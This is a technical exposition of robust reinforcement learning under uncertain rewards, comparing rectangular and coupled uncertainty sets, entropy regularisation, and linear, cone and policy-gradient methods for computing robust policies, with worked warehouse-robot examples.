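Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a policy-dependent term to the objective, a technique called regularisation. The best-known term is an entropy bonus. In each state the agent receives an extra τH(π_s), where τ is a weight and H(π_s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is highest when all actions are equally likely. Researchers use the bonus mainly to encourage exploration and make learning more stable. A robust penalty also adjusts the nominal return by an amount that depends only on the policy, so a reward-robust problem is a regularised one.

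Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove this for rectangular reward sets in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. In each state, the term to subtract is the largest average loss that the allowed errors can cause. For a Euclidean ball, this is α(s)‖π_s‖, as above. When transitions are uncertain too, the term must also depend on the value function. If every reward were zero, errors in the transitions could not lower the return, but a term that depended only on the policy would still subtract something.

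Derman and colleagues also work backwards from standard regularisers to reward sets. For an entropy bonus with τ = 1, they require the adversary to add at least ln(1/π(a | s)) to the nominal reward of each action. The adversary adds as little as it can, so the average addition is Σ π(a | s) ln(1/π(a | s)), which is the entropy. They give similar sets for Tsallis entropy, (1 − ‖π_s‖²)/2, and for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a reference distribution. These sets change with the policy, whereas in an ordinary robust problem the designer fixes the set before the planner chooses a policy.

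Other papers also link regularisation to robustness. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a duality for general regularisers, which gives a robust interpretation of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans and colleagues, 2022) treats regularisation as a game against an imagined adversary who changes the reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) focuses on the entropy bonus and relates it to errors in both rewards and transitions. Gadot and colleagues describe all these studies as limited to rectangular sets.

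An appendix to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse. For any collection of reward functions, coupled or not, some single reward function makes the entropy-regularised policy an optimal robust policy. The proof takes an optimal robust policy π* and sets the reward to ln π*(a | s). With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the agent then maximises the average of ln π*(a | s) − ln π(a | s), which is highest when π equals π*. The paper acknowledges that this offers no shortcut, because finding the right reward function requires solving the robust problem first.

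### Does the entropy set contain the nominal reward?

Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the entropy bonus provides robustness in any useful sense. They study agents that build proteins and other objects step by step, guided by a proxy reward, which is the nominal reward in this setting. Unlike Derman, Geist and Mannor, they derive reward sets that do not depend on the policy. For the entropy bonus, the errors x(a) in a state must satisfy

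Σₐ exp(−x(a)/τ) ≤ 1

If the proxy is exactly right, every x(a) is 0 and the sum equals the number of actions. The set therefore excludes the proxy reward whenever there is more than one action. Every term in the sum is positive, so each must be below 1, which requires every x(a) to be above 0. The set thus contains only reward functions that are higher than the proxy for every action, whereas a designer usually worries that the true reward is lower. With two actions and τ = 1, the smallest equal increase that satisfies the constraint is ln 2, or about 0.69 for each action. A smaller τ brings the set closer to the proxy. Over several steps, the increases accumulate and move the set further away.

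Replacing the sum with an average solves this problem. The condition becomes (1/A) Σₐ exp(−x(a)/τ) ≤ 1, which corresponds to a penalty of τ times the policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The proxy now lies on the edge of the set, and some of the errors can be negative. With two actions and τ = 1, the adversary can lower one reward by 0.5 if it raises the other by at least 1.05. Jiralerspong and colleagues point out that this protects against a fall in either reward but not in both at once.

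The change may make no difference to the policy. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution is ln A − H(π_s), so the two objectives differ by τ ln A per step. If every state has the same number of actions and the task continues forever, this difference adds up to the same constant for every policy. The objection then affects what the value guarantees but not which policy is optimal.

The policies can differ if the number of actions varies between states. The warehouse robot can earn an entropy bonus of up to 0.69τ per step in the sorting room, where it has two actions, but nothing in the bay, where it has one. The bonus therefore rewards it for staying in the sorting room, for reasons unrelated to reward errors. The KL penalty does not, since it is zero in the bay and can also be zero in the sorting room. Similarly, when an agent builds proteins, the bonus can make a huge number of mediocre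 completions outweigh one excellent one.

Jiralerspong and colleagues also test regularisers between the two. In their largest task, designing fluorescent proteins, the average reward of the best distinct candidates was 2.44 with pure entropy regularisation, 2.05 with a KL penalty and 2.95 with a mixture that put a weight of 0.25 on the KL term. Their KL penalty used a reference distribution that favours actions with high estimated value, not a uniform one. The set for the mixture does not contain the proxy either, so containing the proxy does not explain the best score. The scores come from the proxy, so they do not measure how well any of the methods cope with its errors.

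### Entropy over states

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar constant in its reward sets so that the sets always contain the nominal reward. The paper contrasts the usual entropy bonus, which depends on the action probabilities in each state, with a bonus for the entropy of state visits. It describes the first as protection against an adversary with local information about each state, and the second as protection against one that knows how the policy divides its time among all states.

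For the state-entropy bonus, let y(s) be the average amount by which the reward in state s falls short of its nominal value, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. With S states and a budget of ε, the condition on the errors is

τ ln[(1/S) Σₛ exp(y(s)/τ)] ≤ ε

This condition applies to all the states jointly, so a large shortfall in one limits the shortfalls in the others. If d is normalised to sum to 1, the penalty is ε + τ(ln S − H(d)), where H(d) is the entropy of the state visits. Like the coupled penalty α‖d‖_q, this penalty falls as the visits become more even. Ashlag and colleagues derive a similar result for the entropy of visits to state-action pairs, and that result is even closer to the coupled ball.

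The weight τ affects the set much as p affects a norm ball. As τ approaches 0, the condition limits the shortfall in each state separately to ε. The entropy term disappears, and every policy has the same penalty, as with equal (s,a)-rectangular radii. As τ grows, the set expands until it limits only the average shortfall over all states. The adversary can then lower the rewards in frequently visited states by any amount, provided it raises them enough in rarely visited ones. Only a policy that visits every state equally often has its loss limited to ε.

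## How much pessimism the rectangular set adds, and when it adds none

Critics who call rectangular sets conservative can mean two faults, which do not always occur together. A planner may underestimate a policy's worst-case return, or it may choose a policy when another has a better worst case.

Underestimating every policy by the same amount does not affect which one the planner chooses. In the example of four equally visited states, every policy with fixed actions has a penalty of 10 under the rectangular set and 5 under the coupled set, so a planner who compares only these policies picks the same one with either set.

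The planner can also choose the wrong policy even when it estimates that policy's value correctly. For the warehouse robot with a Euclidean ball of radius 2, always staying guarantees 10, while staying with probability 0.87 guarantees 11.57. Under the (s,a)-rectangular hull, the planner correctly rates always staying at 10 but rates the better policy at 8.29, so it keeps the robot in the sorting room.

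A planner that uses the hull loses at most as much true robust return as the hull takes off the value of the best policy. Let π* be the policy with the best true robust return, and let π′ be the policy the planner chooses under the hull. The true robust return of π′ is at least its robust return under the hull, which is at least that of π* under the hull. When the robot faces two possible clients, the hull undervalues π* by 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and the planner loses 10 − 4 = 6 by moving at once.

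### How far the estimate can fall

For a Euclidean ball of radius α, the s-rectangular hull has the full radius α in every state, because the ball contains reward functions whose whole error lies in one state. A deterministic policy then has a penalty of α‖d‖₁ under the hull and α‖d‖₂ under the ball. The rectangular penalty is too large by the factor

‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio lies between 1, for a policy that visits only one state, and √n, for a policy that visits n states equally often. For a policy that visits 100 states equally often, the penalty is ten times too large.

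The ratio can be small even when there are many states. If a policy spends half its time in one state and divides the rest evenly among 99 others, the ratio is only 1.99. Discounting also limits the ratio. If an agent follows a fixed route and never returns to a state, its discounted visit counts are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and the ratio stays below √((1+γ)/(1−γ)), however long the route. This limit is 4.4 for γ = 0.9 and 14.1 for γ = 0.99.

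The largest possible ratio also depends on the norm, and for a ball in the Lp norm it is n^(1/p). With ten equally visited states, the hull multiplies the penalty by 10 if p is 1, by 3.2 if p is 2, and by 1.8 if p is 4. As p goes to infinity, the factor falls to 1 because the ball becomes a cube.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argues that rectangular sets are overly conservative by comparing volumes. The paper studies uncertain transitions, but the geometry is the same for rewards. It shows that as the number of states grows, the ball fills an exponentially smaller share of the smallest box that contains it. With ten states and one action in each, the box has a volume of 1,024α¹⁰ and the ball about 2.55α¹⁰, so the box is about 400 times as large. With twenty states, it is about 40 million times as large.

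The effect on a policy is much smaller than these numbers, since for the same ten and twenty states the penalty grows by a factor of at most 3.2 and 4.5. The adversary picks a single reward function, so the penalty depends only on how far the set extends in the direction that lowers the policy's return fastest. For example, we could add to the ball every reward function that is at least as high in every state as some member of the ball. The volume would become infinite, but no policy's robust return would change. Conversely, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2) has no area but gives the same penalties as its hull.

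Kumar and colleagues also argue that the corners of the box represent large errors in every state at once, which are very unlikely. This argument is better than the comparison of volumes, and it holds even when the errors are independent, as the disc and box for two states showed. Suppose a policy visits ten states once each, and the rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each reward has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 below its nominal value. Allowing for a fall of that size in every state subtracts 16.45 from the return. But some rewards will be too high while others are too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the error in the return has a standard deviation of only √10, or about 3.16. The return has a 5% chance of falling short by more than 5.2, and about a one in ten million chance of falling short by more than 16.45.

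If the reward errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the return has standard deviation σ‖d‖₂, which has the same form as the penalty for a Euclidean uncertainty ball.

### How the hull can lead to a worse policy

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A leads with equal chance to a state worth 1 + u or a state worth 1 − u, where u is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Action B is always worth 0.6. We ignore discounting.

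Whatever u is, action A earns an average of ½(1 + u) + ½(1 − u) = 1. The two uncertain values form the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0), but the rectangular hull of this segment also contains (0, 0). A's worst-case average over the hull is therefore 0, so the planner chooses B and earns 0.4 less on average than it would with A.

B earns less than A under every reward function in the original set, so choosing B does not trade a lower average return for protection against bad cases. A planner who ignored the uncertainty and assumed that u was 0 would have chosen A, so planning with the hull is worse here than ignoring the uncertainty.

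The low estimate does not always lead to a bad choice. If B were worth 1.2, the hull would undervalue A by the same amount, but B would be the right choice anyway.

A's true guarantee depends on how evenly the agent visits the two states. If A leads to the first state with probability q, the guarantee is 1 − |2q − 1|. For q between 0.3 and 0.7 this is more than 0.6, so A is still better than B. At q = 1 the agent reaches only the state worth 1 + u, so the errors cannot cancel and A's true guarantee is 0, the same value the hull gives.

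### When the hull costs nothing

Let U be a compact uncertainty set of reward functions, and let m(s, a) be the lowest reward that any member of U assigns to the pair (s, a). For a policy that visits every pair, the (s,a)-rectangular hull of U gives the correct robust return if and only if m belongs to U, meaning that a single reward function in U attains the minimum at every pair. Otherwise, the hull's estimate is too low.

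To prove this, note that the worst reward function in the hull is m, so the robust return under the hull is Σ m(s, a) d(s, a). If m belongs to U, the adversary can choose it there too, and the two robust returns are equal. Conversely, suppose they are equal. Since U is compact, some member R of U gives the policy its true robust return. Then

Σ [R(s, a) − m(s, a)] d(s, a) = 0

No term in this sum is negative, because m is the lowest possible reward and counts cannot be negative. Every term must therefore be 0. Since every count is positive, R equals m for every pair, so m belongs to U.

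R has to match m only on the pairs the policy visits, and the test does not depend on how often the policy visits each one. So if the hull is exact for one policy that visits every pair, it is exact for all policies, and the planner loses nothing by using it.

This requirement is weaker than the full rectangularity that Grand-Clément and colleagues prove necessary for uncertain transitions, because the set only has to contain the lowest corner of the hull.

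An L∞ ball passes the test because it is already rectangular. A coupled set also passes if its errors rise and fall together, as on the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). For example, a company may not know how much its customers value speed, but if a higher value never lowers any reward, the lowest possible value gives the lowest reward in every state.

The hull is no longer exact when two goals compete. Suppose the reward is w times a score for speed plus (1 − w) times a score for safety, where w is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. If one state scores 1 on speed and 0 on safety, and another scores the reverse, their rewards are w and 1 − w. Lowering one raises the other, as in the choice between A and B. The adversary in the hull can set both rewards to 0, which would require zero weight on both speed and safety, even though the weights must sum to 1.

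An unknown scale can cause the same problem when a task has both rewards and penalties. Suppose a task earns 10 in some states and loses 6 in others, for a nominal return of 4. The designer is unsure of the units, so the true reward function is c times the nominal one, with c between 0.5 and 1.5. The true return is 4c, which is at least 2. But in the hull, the adversary can multiply the rewards by 0.5 and the penalties by 1.5, for a return of 5 − 9 = −4. An agent that can earn 0 by doing nothing will refuse the task, although it is worth doing for every possible value of c.

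The rectangular hull of a Euclidean ball of radius α adds pessimism unless the policy uses only one state-action pair. If a policy uses k pairs, the hull lets all their rewards fall by α at once. That error has length α√k, so the ball excludes it whenever k is greater than 1.

### Growing each set until it covers the truth

In practice, a designer may not know the true uncertainty set and has to choose a shape and a radius. Gadot and colleagues illustrate this with a figure showing an unknown coupled set and two sets that grow around the nominal reward. One is an s-rectangular set with radius α in each state, and the other is a coupled ball of radius α. As α increases, the rectangular set is the first to contain the true set, but it quickly becomes very large. The ball contains the true set at a larger α and is less conservative.

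A fair comparison therefore uses radii that give each set the same probability of containing the true reward function. In the earlier example of ten states with independent normal errors, we set this probability to 95%.

| Set | Radius | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4.28 | 13.5 |
| Box chosen directly | 2.80 in each state | 28.0 |
| Rectangular hull of the ball | 4.28 in each state | 42.8 |

The hull's penalty is √10, or about 3.2, times that of the ball, as the formula predicts. But a designer who wants a box has no reason to start from the ball, and choosing the box directly gives a penalty only about twice the ball's. The difference grows with the number of states. For 1,000 equally visited states, the hull's penalty is 32 times that of the ball, while the penalty for a box chosen directly is only about four times as large. The factor √n is therefore a fair measure of the pessimism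 added when a programmer runs the robust Bellman recursion on a ball, but it overstates the pessimism added by choosing a rectangular set from the start.

(Both sets are more cautious than they need to be for a single policy. Subtracting 5.2 from the return already gives a bound that holds in 95% of cases, even though the true reward function usually lies outside a ball with that penalty.)

A ball also doesn't reduce the pessimism if the true set extends towards the corners of the box. In the choice between A and B, the errors are u in one state and −u in the other. A square with a radius of 1 in each state covers them, but a disc needs a radius of √2. With that disc, the penalty for A is √2 × √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the same as for the square. A guarantees 0 with either set, so the planner chooses B.

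The same happens in any number of dimensions. If the true set contains a reward function with errors of size α in all n states, in either direction, a ball around the nominal reward needs a radius of at least α√n to cover it. The ball's penalty for a deterministic policy is then at least α√n‖d‖₂, which is never less than the box's penalty of α‖d‖₁. A planner can identify A as safe only if the uncertainty set encodes that the two errors are opposed, and a ball can't encode this because it extends equally far in every direction.

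### What a rectangular set still guarantees

The most direct defence of a rectangular hull is that its estimate is still a valid lower bound on the return. If a designer needs a return of at least 5 and the hull gives a lower bound of 6, a more accurate calculation would not change the decision.

A rectangular set also protects a designer who is wrong about the coupling. Action A is safe only because u has the same value in both states. If the two errors are unrelated, both states could be worth 0, and A would then earn 0.6 less than B. If the coupling is real, B earns 0.4 less than A. A designer with little evidence for the coupling may reasonably accept that loss, but there is little reason to accept it when the evidence is strong, such as a known formula that links the two rewards.

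A designer can also keep the rectangular shape and reduce the radius. If the errors in each of n states have a length of at most α/√n, the whole error has a length of at most α, so this smaller set fits inside the ball. For a deterministic policy the three penalties satisfy

(α/√n)‖d‖₁ ≤ α‖d‖₂ ≤ α‖d‖₁

The smaller set gives the right penalty if the policy visits all n states equally often. For any other policy the penalty is too small, as with the halved radii in the four-state example, so the result is no longer guaranteed for every reward function in the ball.

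With unequal radii, a rectangular set can be no more pessimistic than the ball. In their work on uncertain transitions, Kumar and colleagues show that an Lp ball is the union of infinitely many (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way to divide the total radius among the state-action pairs. The same is true for rewards. An adversary with a Euclidean ball can be thought of as dividing its budget among the pairs and then lowering each reward by the full amount assigned to it. The division that lowers a policy's return most is proportional to how often the policy visits each pair. A rectangular set with these radii lies inside the ball and gives exactly the ball's penalty for that policy.

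For any one policy, some rectangular set gives the right answer. But the right set differs from policy to policy, because the worst division of the budget changes with the policy's visits. A planner who compares many policies using one fixed rectangular set will be wrong about some of them.

### Rewards that change over time

The analysis so far assumes that the adversary chooses one reward function for the whole run. If it can choose again at every step and sees which state the agent is in, the s-rectangular hull is the right model even for a coupled set. Only the current state's rewards matter at each step, so in state s the adversary can pick the member of U with the worst rewards for s, then pick a different member when the agent moves to another state. The coupling between states no longer restricts it. If the adversary also sees the action before it chooses, the (s,a)-rectangular hull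 is the right model for the same reason.

Suppose the adversary in the choice between A and B sets u after the agent arrives. It sets u to −1 in the state worth 1 + u and to 1 in the state worth 1 − u. Both states are worth 0, so B is the right choice after all.

Even if the adversary can change the reward, A still earns an average of 1 when the adversary has to set u without knowing where the agent has landed. The warehouse robot is an intermediate case. For the policy that stays with probability 3/4, the table gives the robust return when the adversary can choose between the two clients' reward functions.

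| What the adversary can do | Robust return |
|---|---|
| Choose one client for the whole run | 10 |
| Switch clients on a schedule fixed in advance | 5.56 |
| See the robot's location and choose a client at each step | 2.5 |

The worst schedule uses client A's rewards for the first three steps, while the robot is probably still sorting, and client B's rewards from then on. The adversary chooses it based on where the robot is likely to be at each step, without seeing where it actually is. Seeing the state matters less when the agent's route is more predictable. If the route is fully determined, a schedule can do as much damage as an adversary that watches every step.

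Grand-Clément gives a similar example with uncertain transitions. There are two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model in the set always sends the agent to the first state, and another always sends it to the second. Any fixed model, including a mixture of the two, gives the agent a positive return. An adversary that alternates between the two models keeps the agent moving and reduces its return to 0. Grand-Clément notes that the adversary's problem is then like planning with a hidden state, and that the agent may do better with a policy that changes over time. In another example, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3 and the best policy of any kind guarantees 0.3125.

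With a rectangular set, the designer does not have to decide whether the rewards can change. Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) distinguishes a static model, in which the adversary must make the same choice every time the agent returns to a state-action pair, from a dynamic one, in which the adversary can choose again. As *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) explains, Iyengar proves that the adversary gains nothing from changing its choice if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the agent's policy is stationary. Grand-Clément and colleagues extend this to every convex and compact set of transitions for which the recursion gives the right worst case, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state.

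Gadot and colleagues' claim that the rectangularity condition is "solely motivated by computational concerns" is too strong. Rectangularity correctly describes the situation when an opponent sets the rewards and can react to the agent's location, as a competitor might by changing its prices. Their criticism is much more convincing for the errors they have in mind, such as those of a trained reward model, which makes the same mistakes on every visit and does not adjust them to the agent's position.

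They also contrast robust planning with research on reward attacks, where the false reward usually stays the same from one visit to the next. They say a robust agent can handle "arbitrary time-varying rewards within the uncertainty set". This is true for an s-rectangular set but not for the coupled balls they recommend, because the coupled penalty α‖d‖_q applies only if the reward function stays the same for the whole run. In the example with four equally visited states, an adversary that reacts to the state can make a policy with fixed actions lose 10, while the coupled penalty accounts for a loss of only 5.

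The coupled guarantee still holds under some changes over time. If the rewards vary at random around the same average at every step, regardless of where the agent is, the expected return is the same as under that average, so the guarantee holds as long as the average lies in the set. Gadot and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work and don't claim that their method handles them.

### Changing the plan halfway

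Another argument for rectangular sets comes from economics and does not need an opponent. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) studies a person who considers a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges every plan by its worst expected outcome. The person must be dynamically consistent, which means that a plan that is best at the start must still be best when the person reconsiders it later. This requirement leads to rectangular sets of distributions.

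Their theory is about uncertain probabilities, but the same conflict can arise with uncertain rewards. Suppose that after choosing A and reaching one of the two states, the agent can either keep the state's value or exchange it for a sure 0.5. At the start, the best plan against the coupled set is to choose A and keep the state's value, which guarantees an average of 1. But if the agent plans again once it reaches a state, the worst case for keeping is 0, whether the state is worth 1 + u or 1 − u. The agent therefore always takes the 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it could have had from B.

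With the rectangular hull, the agent avoids this problem. It values both states at 0 from the start, so A with the option to exchange is worth 0.5. It chooses B, gets 0.6, and never has a reason to change its plan.

The argument is strong for an agent that replans with the same uncertainty set and worst-case rule, because it will abandon the plan that guarantees 1 and so cannot count on that guarantee. An agent that computes a policy once and then follows it keeps whatever it finds in either state and earns an average of 1, whatever u is. Rectangularity achieves consistency by lowering the value of A to what an agent that abandons its plan would get. Committing to the original plan also achieves consistency, without giving up the better policy.

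## Computing a robust policy for a coupled reward set

The robust Bellman recursion solves the wrong problem when the reward set is coupled, so an agent that commits to one policy needs another way to find it. If only the rewards are uncertain, the agent can use convex optimisation, first choosing an occupancy measure and then computing the action probabilities from it.

### Why the occupancy measure makes the problem easy

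Suppose the warehouse robot stays in the sorting room with probability x. Its nominal return is 16 + 0.8x/(1 − 0.8x), which curves upwards in x and is therefore awkward to maximise. In terms of y, the discounted number of sorting steps, the return is 16 + 0.8y, which is linear. In any MDP, the return is linear in the discounted counts as well as in the reward, and the possible counts form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

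Gadot and colleagues conclude from this that the planner needs only stationary policies. Any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of states and actions, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. The two policies earn the same return under every reward function, so they have the same worst-case return. Gadot and colleagues assume a convex reward set, but the argument does not use convexity, in line with Grand-Clément's result for compact sets.

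The other conclusion, that it doesn't matter whether the planner or the adversary commits first, does require convexity. If the adversary must first pick one of the robot's three reward functions, the robot can earn 20 under the nominal reward, 16 under client A's and 20 under client B's. The adversary picks client A's and the robot earns 16, but when the robot commits first, it can guarantee only 10. Adding all weighted averages of the three reward functions makes the two values equal, because the adversary can then commit to the equal average of the two clients' rewards, which limits the robot to 10.

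A planner who commits to a policy before the reward is chosen can replace any compact reward set with its convex hull without changing the policy's worst-case return. The return is linear in the reward, so a weighted average of several reward functions never gives a lower return than the worst of them.

### The optimisation program

For a finite list of reward functions R₁, …, R_K, the planner solves

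maximise t
subject to t ≤ Σ Rᵢ(s, a) d(s, a) for every i
Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every s
d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right of the second constraint runs over all pairs (s′, a′). At the solution, t is the best robust return. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard linear programming software solves the problem efficiently. None of the constraints requires the reward set to be rectangular.

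For the robot, the balance conditions leave only y free, with a count of 1 − 0.2y for moving and 4 − 0.8y for loading. The return is 16 − 3.2y under client A's reward and 4 + 3.2y under client B's. The smaller of the two returns is highest where they are equal, at y = 1.875 and t = 10. The corresponding policy stays with probability 3/4.

A solver also returns a weight for each reward function. Here the weights are 1/2 for each client's reward and 0 for the nominal reward, and together they form the adversary's best mixture.

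If linear inequalities describe the set, the planner does not have to list its corners. Suppose that each of 100 rewards may be too high by up to 1, but that the errors add up to at most 10. This coupled set has more than 17 trillion corners. The adversary's best attack is to lower the ten most visited rewards by 1 each, so the penalty is the sum of the ten largest counts. By linear programming duality, that sum is also the smallest value of

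10λ + Σ z(s, a), where λ + z(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) and λ, z(s, a) ≥ 0

The planner can therefore maximise Σ R0(s, a) d(s, a) − 10λ − Σ z(s, a) over d, λ and z together. The uncertainty adds only 101 variables and 100 constraints to the ordinary planning problem, not counting the requirement that the new variables be nonnegative. Grand-Clément describes the same step for polytopes in general.

For a Euclidean ball, where the penalty is α‖d‖₂, the program becomes

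maximise Σ R0(s, a) d(s, a) − αt
subject to ‖d‖₂ ≤ t and the balance conditions

This is a second-order cone program, another standard type that solvers handle well. An ellipsoid changes only the matrix inside the norm, so a planner can account for correlated errors with little extra computation. For an L1 ball, the condition on t becomes t ≥ d(s, a) for every pair, and the program is linear again.

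### Planning against hidden sensors

The linear program for a finite list goes back at least to 2003, when McMahan and colleagues wrote it for costs instead of rewards. In their main example, a robot crosses a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. Each sensor placement gives one cost function, which penalizes the robot for being anywhere a sensor can see it. These sets of cost functions are strongly coupled because a camera watching one corridor cannot watch another at the same time. The robot's best plan is usually random. On one map, it randomizes among several routes to three possible goals, and the opponent almost always uses one of four sensor placements.

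McMahan and colleagues also found a way to avoid solving the full program by alternating between two simpler tasks. An ordinary planner finds the best policy for the adversary's current mixture of costs and adds it to a list. A small linear program then finds the adversary's best mixture against the listed policies.

Suppose the adversary starts with client A in the warehouse robot example. The robot's best reply is to move to the bay at once. The adversary prefers client B against that policy, and the best reply to B is to stay in the sorting room forever. With both policies on the list, the adversary does best by giving each client a weight of 1/2. Every policy then earns 10, so no new policy can improve on the list and the method stops.

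The resulting plan is to move at once with probability 5/8 and stay forever with probability 3/8. A robot that makes this choice once, at the start, has the same expected counts as one that stays with probability 3/4 at every step.

The method also bounds how far its current solution is from optimal. The planner can already guarantee the value of the small program, and no policy can guarantee more than the best reply earns against the current mixture. The user can stop once the gap between these two values is small enough.

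A long list of cost functions slows this method down. Two sensors and 100 possible positions, for example, give 4,950 placements. McMahan and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also builds up the adversary's list one cost function at a time. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 placements, this version took 1.9 seconds and the full linear program took 56.8 seconds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the times were 18.3 and 8,713 seconds, though the second time was partly due to the computer running short of memory.

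### A gradient method for norm balls

All these methods need the transition probabilities, and the full programs also need a variable for every state-action pair. Gadot and colleagues wanted a method that could extend to large problems where the agent learns from experience, so they use policy gradient, which repeatedly changes the action probabilities in the direction that raises the return fastest.

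The basic method still uses known transition probabilities. Each round has four steps, shown here for the robot example, with a Euclidean ball of radius 1 and a policy that stays with probability 3/4.

1. Compute the occupancy. Start with the starting distribution and repeatedly apply d_new(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ P_π(s | s′) d(s′), where P_π(s | s′) is the probability of going from s′ to s under the policy. For the sorting room and the bay, this gives (1, 0), then (1.6, 0.2), then (1.96, 0.48), and eventually (2.5, 2.5).
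2. Subtract the frequency penalty from the reward of each pair, which gives the worst reward function for this policy. Sorting is now worth 3.41, moving −0.20 and loading 3.22.
3. Evaluate the policy under these rewards with the ordinary Bellman recursion. In the sorting room, staying has a Q-value of 14.86 and moving has one of 12.67.
4. Take a gradient step. The gradient for each action is its Q-value times the number of visits to the state, 2.5 in this case. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the action probabilities, then project the result onto the nearest valid probabilities. With a step size of 0.01, the probability of staying rises from 0.75 to 0.777.

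The next round starts again from the new policy. The probability of staying settles near 0.95, where the two actions have equal Q-values.

The gradient treats the worst reward function as fixed, even though it changes with the policy. This is correct because the adversary has already minimised the return. Near a minimum, a small adjustment of the reward changes the return by much less than the adjustment itself, so only the direct effect of the policy counts. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.)

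Evaluating a policy to within ε takes O(S²A log(1/ε)) operations for S states and A actions, the same order as without uncertainty. Each sweep goes through every combination of state, action and next state, and the number of sweeps grows in proportion to log(1/ε).

### How fast the method converges

In this problem, every local maximum is a global maximum, so gradient methods cannot get stuck at a lower one. This is because the robust return is concave in the occupancy measure. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, as Gadot and colleagues assume, each policy also corresponds to exactly one occupancy measure, so a local maximum among policies is also one among occupancy measures.

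Gadot and colleagues prove that after k rounds the gap to the best robust return is at most a constant divided by k, so reaching a policy within ε of the best takes O(1/ε) rounds. They compare this with a bound of O(1/ε⁴) for policy gradient with uncertain transitions. The last step of their proof uses a result from the workshop paper *Towards Faster Global Convergence of Robust Policy Gradient Methods* (2023).

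Ordinary policy gradient also has a bound of O(1/ε), but the bound for the coupled ball grows much faster with the number of states and actions. Gadot and colleagues list SA/ε for the ordinary problem and (SA)^((1+2p)/p) A/ε for the coupled ball. With ten states, five actions and p = 2, the second expression is about 1,800 times the first. Both bounds are upper limits that omit constants, so the real difference in running time may be much smaller.

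The theorem covers only values of p strictly between 1 and infinity. The case p = ∞ doesn't need it, because the best nominal policy is then already the robust one. The case p = 1 is harder because the penalty is α times the largest count, which has no gradient where two counts tie for the largest. For the robot with an L1 ball, the best policy lies at such a tie for every radius above 0.8. The robot stays with probability 0.8, which makes the counts for sorting and loading equal. The linear program still finds this policy.

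The proof also has a gap for p above 2. It requires a single constant that limits how quickly the gradient can change. But when p is above 2, q is below 2, and the second derivative of ‖d‖_q grows without limit as a count approaches 0, which happens whenever a policy stops using an action. The proof therefore establishes the convergence rate for the Euclidean ball, but not for every p in the stated range.

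### Why greedy improvement fails

In an ordinary MDP, a planner can improve a policy by switching to the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Repeating this step soon leads to an optimal policy. Gadot and colleagues point out that this does not work with a coupled ball, because changing the policy changes the occupancy measure, and the adversary changes the rewards in response.

In the robot example, a greedy planner can fail to converge. Suppose the uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball of radius 1 and the robot always stays in the sorting room. The adversary puts its whole budget on sorting, which lowers that reward to 3. Staying then has a Q-value of 15 and moving has a Q-value of 16, so the planner switches to moving. The adversary shifts its budget to moving and loading, which makes the Q-values 13.50 for staying and 11.88 for moving, so the planner switches back. It alternates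 forever between policies that guarantee 15 and 11.88, and never finds the randomized policy that guarantees 15.12. Small gradient steps avoid this because they let the adversary's response build up gradually.

The value function also no longer gives the worst-case return from each state. In the four-step example, the bay has a value of 16.08 under the reward function that is worst for a robot starting in the sorting room. If the robot started in the bay, the adversary would use its whole budget on loading and the worst-case return would be 15. The starting distribution appears in the balance conditions of the optimisation program, so the planner has to solve the problem again if the robot will start elsewhere.

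### Learning from samples

Gadot and colleagues adapt their method to large problems with an actor-critic algorithm, which learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its Q-values (the critic). They add a third learned function that estimates the occupancy. The agent collects experience under the nominal reward, and the algorithm subtracts the frequency penalty when it updates the critic. Training requires no perturbed rewards, and the method can be built on top of existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

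The paper only sketches a proof that this version converges. In the sketch, the policy changes much more slowly than the occupancy and Q-value estimates, so both stay nearly correct for the current policy. Standard results on two-timescale algorithms would then apply. The sketch gives no rate of convergence and assumes that the occupancy estimate becomes accurate.

The update rule in the paper does not ensure this. After a step from s to s′, it moves the estimate d(s) towards μ(s) + γd(s′), where μ(s) is 1 on the first step of a run and 0 afterwards. This is backwards because visits to a state lead to visits to its successors, so d(s′) should depend on d(s), as in the four-step method. When the warehouse robot is in the bay, it is never on its first step and its next state is always the bay. The rule therefore keeps moving the bay's estimate towards 0.8 times itself until it reaches 0, while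 the true count is 2.5.

If the code follows the printed rule, the agent trains against a different adversary from the one in the theory. For the robot, that adversary would leave the reward for loading unchanged, although the robot loads more than it does anything else. The error does not affect the basic version, which computes the occupancy from known transition probabilities.

### Why uncertain transitions are harder

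With uncertain transitions, the balance conditions themselves contain the unknown probabilities, so the set of possible occupancy measures changes with the adversary's choice.

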